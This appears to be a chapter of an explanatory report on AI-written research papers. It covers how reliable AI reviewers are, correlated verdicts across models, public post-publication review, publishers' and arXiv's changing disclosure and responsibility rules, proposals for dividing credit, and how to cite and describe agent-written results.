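When an AI reviewer finds no errors, how much that lowers the chance of one depends on the share of errors the reviewer catches. Suppose a paper has a 25% chance of containing a serious error. If the reviewer catches 70% of such errors and raises no false alarms, a clean review lowers the chance to 9%. If it catches 26%, the chance falls only to 20%.

AI reviewers' comments can still be very good. Kim and colleagues had 45 scientists spend 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. On a combined measure of whether a criticism was correct, significant and well supported, GPT-5.2 scored 60%, against 48% for the best human referee of each paper. The comparison somewhat favored the AI reviewers, because they could submit at most five criticisms, while the average human made nearly nine, including minor ones. But about a quarter of the AI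 reviewers' criticisms were ones no human referee had raised. *PRISM* (2026) found that one AI reviewer raised 64% of the critical flaws in a pooled list, compared with 31% for human reviews.

Unlike the human referees, the AI reviewers often misjudged the conventions of a subfield, lost track of material in long supplements and inflated small issues. The last problem also appeared in the shadow evaluation, where AI reviews raised most of the points that led the original authors to reject the papers but buried them among minor ones.

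### When several models agree

A reader might ask three models to check a proof and feel reassured when all three approve. Kohli's study of nine models, described earlier, gives a formula for how much that is worth. If *k* models have errors with an average correlation of *ρ*, their votes carry about as much information as

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. Kohli measured a correlation of 0.39, which gives the 2.2 votes already reported for nine models and 1.7 for three. No number of models could count as more than 1/0.39, or about 2.6. The best single model did as well as the whole panel or better. The figure for proofs may differ, but a similar pattern appears in reviews. Kim and colleagues found an overlap of 21% between the criticisms of two AI reviewers and 3% between those of two human referees.

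Models may also make the same mistake because they receive the same faulty input. Three models reading the extracted text of Chapter 6, which was missing the bar, could all have reported the same nonexistent error.

Unlike approval, an objection from an AI reviewer points to a line that the reader can check, so it doesn't matter whether the model that made it is independent of the others. Idrissi, a mathematician in Paris, describes in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* (2026) giving a promising argument to two or three other models and asking what is wrong with it. He doesn't treat their agreement as confirmation, but finds that their objections often save him time. Asking more models produces more objections. In Litvak's test, pooling every system's comments raised the number of errors caught from 71 to 93, but the reader then has to sort through many more comments, some of them wrong.

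### Review after publication

Anyone can examine a preprint, and this public review has some advantages over refereeing. Public reviewers choose papers they care about, have no deadline, and can use code and proofs that a referee may never open. They can also correct each other in public, as happened with Chapter 6. In February 2026, experts and other readers criticised one of OpenAI's attempts at First Proof, a set of research problems, and OpenAI reassessed an argument that had at first looked likely to be correct.

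But nobody has to take part, and public attention goes to famous problems, whereas a journal editor finds at least one person to read each paper that goes to review. The ten results from August attracted 18 assessments, and the 722 papers from October would need about 1,300 to get the same coverage. If no one has objected to a paper, perhaps no one has read it, so the lack of objections is evidence in its favor only if the reader knows that a competent person has looked at it.

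Public review can't replace the author's word where readers depend on it, as they do for the samples in the river survey. A system's good record can't replace new checks either. Idrissi points out that a model may do worse after an update or on a different subject, and that people will only notice if independent audits continue.

Readers who check a paper can make public review more useful by publishing what they did, even if they found nothing wrong. Sienicki and Sienicki recommend recording the exact version of the manuscript, the parts checked, any AI help and what remains unresolved. If a reader writes "I checked sections 2 to 4 of version 3 and did not read the appendix", the next reader knows to begin with the appendix.

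## How rules on disclosure, responsibility and credit are changing

How much a reader can infer from a missing disclosure statement depends partly on the rules the author had to follow. Journals and preprint servers agree that people are responsible for a paper even if AI wrote it, but they differ on which uses of AI an author must disclose. Several rewrote their rules in 2026.

### What publishers require

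Many medical journals follow the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). In January, ICMJE (2026) added a section on AI. Under ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors*, authors should disclose at submission whether and how they used AI, in both the cover letter and the paper. Under *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, they should also name the tool and state its purpose. Journals can treat a failure to disclose as misconduct in some circumstances. Even help with spelling seems to require disclosure. *Editors’ Role in Ensuring Responsible Use of AI* describes such help as generally acceptable, but still calls for authors to disclose whether and how they used AI.

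The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals, issued guidelines on AI in February 2023. The Geological Society of America's *Authorship and Artificial Intelligence Tools Policy* tells authors to follow them by describing any AI use in detail in a separate section of the paper. A 2024 version of Springer's *Guidance on Use of LLMs (Large Language Models)* asks for the disclosure in the Methods section.

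Oxford University Press updated its guidelines in September 2026 and now expects authors to disclose any significant use of AI in articles and books. The open-access publisher PLOS has also changed its rules, and its medical editors explained the changes on 2 December in *Updated PLOS Medicine policies on the use of artificial intelligence* (Routledge, 2026).

| Rules | What authors should disclose | What the rules forbid or restrict |
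|---|---|---|
| ICMJE | Any use of AI, with the tool, how they used it and why | AI as an author; AI-generated material as a primary source |
| Geological Society of America, following COPE | Any use, including in images, tables and data analysis | AI as an author |
| Springer's guidance | Use of a language model | AI as an author |
| Oxford University Press | Any significant use | Careless use of AI tools with unpublished or copyrighted work |
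| arXiv | Any significant use, following the customs of the field | AI as an author; unchecked AI output |

An author who used a chatbot only to correct grammar should say so when submitting to a journal that follows ICMJE, but probably doesn't have to on arXiv. These differences hardly matter for agent-written papers, because an author who conceals that agents did the research breaks every rule in the table. A reader with good evidence of this, such as a log or an admission, can report it to the editor, but a flag from an AI-text detector isn't enough evidence.

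The rules are less helpful for finding out how authors checked the work. ICMJE tells authors to review AI output carefully, but it asks them to disclose only which tool they used, how they used it and why. An author could comply without telling readers whether anyone opened the cited sources.

Many authors would also struggle to write an accurate disclosure. In Oxford University Press's survey of more than 2,600 researchers, only 36% said they record their AI use while they work, so most of the others would have to reconstruct it from memory. One respondent admitted making AI use undetectable because they weren't sure what to disclose. A global standard for reporting AI use is in preparation, and it would help most if it listed what authors should record from the first day of a project.

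### How arXiv became stricter

arXiv holds each author fully responsible for everything in a paper, including any part that AI wrote. This is the strict standard that Levy doubts many human authors can meet. Over the past year, arXiv has made it harder to post papers and riskier to post careless ones.

In autumn 2025, arXiv stopped accepting computer science review articles and position papers that had not passed peer review. It blamed low-effort papers written by language models but published no figures. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (Antoniak, 2026) found that AI-generated text was more common among reviews than among other papers. But reviews are a small part of the total, so there were almost six times as many AI-generated papers of other kinds as AI-generated reviews. At that ratio, even a complete ban on reviews would remove only about one in seven AI-generated papers. It could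 also halve the number of papers in the field of Computers and Society.

Until January 2026, a newcomer needed only an email address from a university or similar institution to post on arXiv. Since 21 January, first-time authors have needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field (Library Learning Space, 2026). People who had already posted in the same section are exempt.

In May, arXiv announced the one-year ban described in the section on references. It applies when a paper contains "incontrovertible evidence" that the authors did not check a model's output. Dietterich's examples, quoted by 404 Media, include fabricated references and leftover comments from the model, such as a note to replace illustrative data with real numbers.

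Since 1 October, arXiv has limited each person to two submissions per calendar month and three papers in progress at once. Moderators could already limit prolific authors at their discretion, according to Gault (2026), but the new limit applies to everyone. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls it a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

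The cap protects a small group of volunteer moderators. 澎湃新闻 (2026), a Chinese outlet relaying a report in *Nature*, writes that nearly 300 moderators handle about 1,000 papers a day, with almost 4,000 more waiting. Split equally, that is three or four papers a day each, on top of their jobs.

Submissions still reached a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4% more than in September, whereas September's total was about a third higher than July's. The cap may have slowed the growth, but one month of data is too little to tell. Most researchers never post three papers in a month, so the cap can do little to limit a rise caused by many people writing slightly more.

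The cap is also easy to avoid. The blogger telescoper (2026) points out that it applies to whoever submits the paper, so co-authors can take turns. Gusev and Bernal Neira would need almost two years to post their 45 potential papers if only one of them submitted, but less than a year if they alternated. One person would need 30 years to post OpenAI's 722 papers, so a release of that size has to go elsewhere.

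Avasthi (2026) objects to the principle of the limit. Rejected papers count towards it, and in her view arXiv has let its volunteers' available time determine how much science enters the record. That is a fair description, but without a limit, a few people with agents could fill the queue and delay everyone else. Faster moderation would be a better solution. Dietterich told *Nature* that arXiv is testing language models for this but is far from using them.

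### Can arXiv enforce the ban?

arXiv finds suspect papers with a detection program, and readers can report papers that it missed by filing a Code of Conduct complaint, as CERN Courier (2026) explains. A moderator then documents the problem and a section chair has to confirm it before arXiv imposes the ban, according to the news aggregator Particle News. Authors can appeal.

Dietterich wrote that after the year, a banned author's papers must first be accepted by a reputable peer-reviewed journal or conference. But Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier in July that this applies only in some cases, depending on the reason for the ban, and usually ends after three such papers.

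Co-authors normally share responsibility if they agreed to be listed. If a member of a collaboration of thousands posts a bad paper without permission, arXiv leaves the main punishment to the collaboration and does not ban everyone on the list. Sigurðsson says there have been several cases of unauthorised posting, some by outsiders who added a collaboration's name without telling it. A famous collaboration listed as an author may therefore know nothing about the paper, and its website is a good place to check.

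Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Times Higher Education that the ban may be too much work to enforce. The study by Zhao and colleagues implies that thousands of papers with fabricated references reach arXiv every year, and arXiv would have to decide each case and perhaps hear an appeal. If arXiv punishes only a few of the authors, the rest have little reason to be more careful.

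A rough calculation suggests that enforcement is difficult but not hopeless. If there are 3,000 cases a year and each takes a moderator and a section chair an hour each, the total is 6,000 hours, or about 20 hours a year for each of the 300 moderators, before any appeals. arXiv could also start with the worst cases, such as the paper in Topaz's audit in which 18 of the 30 references were fabricated. Anna Abalkina, a research integrity campaigner in Berlin, supports the ban partly because she thinks it mainly targets paper mills, businesses that sell authorship of fake papers.

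Few figures are available so far to judge it by. 澎湃新闻 reports that arXiv banned a group of authors in May but gives no number. Readers who find a fabricated reference can help by reporting it, but they should first check that it isn't a real work with a garbled entry, which is much more common.

The ban also covers only one kind of carelessness. If an agent copies its references from a database and leaves no stray comments in the paper, arXiv has no "incontrovertible" evidence to act on, even if half the paper's numbers come from the wrong experiment. The absence of a ban is therefore very weak evidence that an author's papers are sound.

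### Should disclosure be compulsory?

Kretschmer wants every journal and conference in the mathematical sciences to require a detailed disclosure. He argues that these fields never had a reproducibility crisis like psychology's because proofs backed their results, so mathematicians never made research ethics a regular part of their training. Now that models can produce proofs faster than referees can read them, he thinks mathematicians need that training.

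He found the disclosure rule at the SODA 2027 conference so vague that he calls it effectively useless, and only a few of the well-meaning authors wrote enough to help a referee. Authors will answer a question about "AI use" with statements like "we used ChatGPT", but it is harder to be vague when the rule asks which lemmas a model proved and who checked them.

A more detailed rule would do little about Turner's objection, described earlier, that disclosure puts honest authors at a disadvantage while dishonest ones say nothing. In Oxford University Press's survey, 44% of authors feared that disclosure would make others think less of their work. Kretschmer's proposal needs some enforcement to address Turner's objection. Editors could ask for the logs of a few randomly chosen papers and reject any whose disclosure turns out to be false, so that dishonest authors would risk being caught. These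 checks would take little of honest authors' time.

Readers can disregard where a result came from only if they can check the result themselves, as they can with a Lean proof but not with the river survey. Some people would disregard origin in every case, since a correct result is correct whatever its history. But even a proved theorem's history may matter for deciding whose idea it was, as in the Navier–Stokes dispute.

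It would make sense to require more disclosure when readers can check less of a paper. A theorem with a complete Lean proof might need three lines of disclosure, while a survey whose data nobody can collect again might need a full record of who did what and when.

People also disagree about what to disclose. Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, recommends describing what the tools did, such as searching for counterexamples or repairing a proof, and keeping product names in a separate technical record to avoid turning disclosures into advertisements for AI companies. ICMJE asks for the name of the tool. Readers benefit from having both, because they can use the description to decide which parts to check and the name to see whether the same model wrote and reviewed a proof, in which case its approval means little.

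### The Leiden Declaration

Mathematicians have also tried to agree on standards for their whole field. After a conference in Leiden in September 2025, a working group of 16 people spent eight months writing the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026). The International Mathematical Union has endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people have signed it.

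It asks authors to include a section called "Tool and computational resource disclosure", which covers proof assistants and other software as well as language models. It also keeps credit and responsibility with people. Even if a model produced an argument, the human authors are responsible for its correctness and for citing earlier work completely.

The declaration's most useful recommendation for readers is that authors who use models have a duty to search for the people whose work made the result possible, because models often reuse ideas without naming their source. If authors can't attribute an idea satisfactorily, they should say so in the paper. Gupta and Pruthi's findings on borrowed ideas support this recommendation. A sentence such as "we searched for the origin of this construction and did not find it" is more informative than silence, and gives specialists a reason to supply the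 missing name.

The declaration is not binding, and it fits OpenAI's 722 papers badly. It gives responsibility exclusively to human authors, but those papers don't name any. It also calls for results to keep appearing in peer-reviewed journals, proceedings and books, with press releases and blog posts only in support. Given the average delays at mathematics journals, this would have kept the Navier–Stokes proof out of the formal record for a year or more. But the declaration also suggests that societies might require a human description of the central argument in any proof found by AI. This would answer Friedman's complaint that nobody at OpenAI could be asked about a difficult step, since somebody would have had to understand the step to describe it.

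### Dividing the credit

Three proposals would divide the credit for such work in different ways.

Guo would subtract from a paper everything that standard AI tools can reproduce, even if a person did it by hand. The rest is the human contribution, such as choosing the problem, making the decisive observation, inventing a concept or taking responsibility for the mathematics. For the epidemic paper, this would remove the code, the runs and probably the draft, and leave the choice of question. Most of the credit for the river survey would stay with whoever did the fieldwork.

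This method is attractive because it treats every paper alike. An author gains nothing by hiding the use of a model, because the evaluator subtracts the same work either way. The method therefore answers Turner's objection better than a stricter disclosure rule would.

Deciding what "standard tools" can reproduce is difficult. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof took about ten thousand agents, which few people could afford to run. If a model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, it is unclear whether the solution counts as reproducible. The test also has to use a model that was not trained on the paper, since a newer one may reproduce the answer from its training data. A hiring committee could hardly run such tests on every publication, so it would have to guess.

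Yang Lu, Rabimba Karanjai and colleagues at the University of Houston would grade papers instead, as Yanjiang describes in *When Machines Write Science*. Referees would first decide whether a paper is valid and new, regardless of who wrote it. They would then give it one of three grades for the human contribution:

| Grade | Human contribution | Who gets the credit |
|---|---|---|
| A | An existing AI pipeline could have done everything | The developers of the pipeline |
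| B | A person gave crucial direction at identifiable stages | Shared |
| C | The central idea was beyond the reach of current pipelines | The human authors |

The grade depends on the date, so a kind of work that earns a C today might earn an A next year. This is fair to people who did something hard before it became easy, as long as the grade is always reported with its date.

The Houston team tried the scheme on two cases and gave one an A and the other a C. The hard cases will be the Bs, where someone has to decide whether choosing a method or interpreting an odd result was crucial. Crediting the developers for grade A papers is also questionable, because they may never have seen the paper and the idea may have come from a researcher whose work the model was trained on. A reader also can't tell from the grade whom to ask about an error.

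The team also proposes separate "benchmark slots" for fully disclosed automated research. Agents4Science, the conference that required AI main authors, was an early venue of this kind. Such venues let authors be frank about what an agent did and let referees learn what these papers look like. But they attract only people willing to say that a machine did the work, and those who want the prestige of an ordinary publication will keep submitting elsewhere.

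Trombetti describes how people contribute to an AI proof in different ways. One person prompts the model and selects an argument, another spends days finding and repairing a gap, and a third turns fifty pages into five that a student can follow. ProofForum, his website for AI-generated mathematics, is meant to make each contribution visible. Users can correct a proof, point out that the result is already known or certify that the argument seems right. The site could also save computing by showing which attempts have already failed.

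Guo and Trombetti would give very different amounts of credit to the person who rewrites the proof. Trombetti regards the rewriting as a real intellectual contribution. Guo lists reorganising an exposition among the things AI tools do well, so he would subtract much of it from the person's credit. They may disagree partly about how good the tools are. A model can shorten a proof, but somebody still has to notice which lemma is the interesting part.

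Recording who did what seems the most practical of the three proposals. It doesn't require anyone to judge what a model could have done, and it tells readers who did each part of the work, as Levy's last option would. Its weakness is that ProofForum, like other kinds of public review, depends on people taking part.

### Doing without papers or journals

Some mathematicians think that better rules for papers won't solve the main problem. Morris (2026), in *Let's stop writing papers…*, suggests using the time spent writing papers for other work, including a continually updated encyclopedia of theorems and methods, large open collaborations that also publish failed attempts, and guides to the new results worth knowing. These would all help readers faced with hundreds of agent-written papers. But Morris, a postdoctoral researcher, admits that publication lists will still decide most jobs and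 grants, and plans to finish several papers of his own.

Goldman (2026), in *Do We Still Need Mathematical Journals?*, would keep papers and drop the journals. Of the five things journals traditionally do, he says arXiv already handles two, distributing papers and establishing who was first. He says specialists usually know whether a result matters long before a journal accepts it, and acceptance took a median of 12 to 17 months at four mathematics journals. He no longer believes that acceptance guarantees a correct proof, and he trusts an audit by a language model more than one by a person, including himself. Journals' remaining function is to rank people for jobs, and he offers no replacement for that.

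He is right about acceptance but may be too confident in AI audits. Teo and colleagues' AI reviewer found few of the known flaws in withdrawn papers.

His plan also depends on arXiv, which has been relying more on peer-reviewed venues. It now requires some banned authors, and everyone who writes a computer science review, to go through one first. If journals disappeared, arXiv would have to do that filtering itself, with the same 300 volunteers. Goldman suggests a second repository, Hexagon, for raw AI output, leaving arXiv for papers that somebody has worked through and understood. Readers would then at least know which kind of paper they were looking at.

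### How to cite an agent-written result

None of these proposals has been widely adopted yet, so anyone who cites an agent-written paper today has to give credit under the existing rules.

- **Keep the author line as it is.** If the paper lists "OpenAI", so should the reference. ICMJE says not to list or cite AI as an author, so the name of the model belongs in the text.
- **Give the version and the date.** Agent-written papers can change quickly after release, and a later version may have a different proof or a smaller claim.
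- **Say what supports the claim.** A reader who sees only "Lech's conjecture holds" with a reference will assume that somebody has checked it. "OpenAI reports a proof of Lech's conjecture, but its Lean code covers only Corollary 5.4" is accurate, if that is still true of the version cited.
- **Cite the files too.** If the argument depends on a Lean proof, a dataset or a log, the reference should lead to that file in its exact version.
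- **Credit the people behind the idea.** This may mean citing a paper that the agent left out.
- **Credit the checking.** Someone who relies on an audit or a corrected proof should cite the person who produced it.

Taken literally, ICMJE's ban on citing AI-generated material as a primary source would stop a medical paper from citing the epidemic simulation as the source of its own result. The ban was probably written with chatbot answers in mind. Until ICMJE clarifies this, an author can ask the editor, and cite the code and output alongside the paper.

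Readers should also be careful about calling a later result independent. Zhou's two examples, which refute the conjecture in Chapter 4 of OpenAI's August release, came from outside the company, but Sienicki and Sienicki note that Zhou disclosed help from GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The examples are still good evidence if they check out, but a citation should not present them as the work of someone who used no AI. Sienicki and Sienicki label each review in their audit as done by people alone, done by people with AI help, or led by an AI and then checked and adopted by a person. They leave a review unlabelled if the record doesn't show which applies.

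### What a paper should state if it wants readers to believe it

The authors of the epidemic paper could write something like this:

> Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the simulation code, ran it and drafted sections 2 to 4. The first author chose the question and wrote the rest of the paper, and the second author chose the contact rates. The agent completed 31 runs and abandoned 6. We report the average of ten runs we specified on 2 November, before the first run. The first author reran those ten, traced every number in the abstract to a log and opened all 40 cited sources. Nobody has checked the proof in the appendix line by line. The first author is responsible for the simulation, and the second for the contact rates. The repository contains the prompts, the code and the logs of all 37 runs.

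This goes well beyond what any publisher in the table clearly requires, but it takes only a few minutes to write if the authors kept notes. Readers can check most of it. The logs should show 37 runs, and the plan should have a date that the authors could not have altered. Readers can use the sentence about the appendix to decide where to start checking. That sentence also makes the rest more credible, since authors who only wanted to impress would have left it out.

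For a theorem, the paper should instead say which results have Lean proofs, who compared the formal statements with the written ones, what axioms the proofs use and where the proofs depart from the text. If the paper claims to be new, it should list the searches done and the closest earlier works, with a sentence on how each work differs. For measurements like those in the river survey, it should name the people who took them and say where the samples are.

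Authors who can't supply some of this should say so, for example by writing "We did not keep the logs of the early runs." Missing logs are a weakness, and readers should treat the reported result with more caution because of them. But it is better for readers to learn this from the authors than to discover it after a day of trying to reproduce the result.
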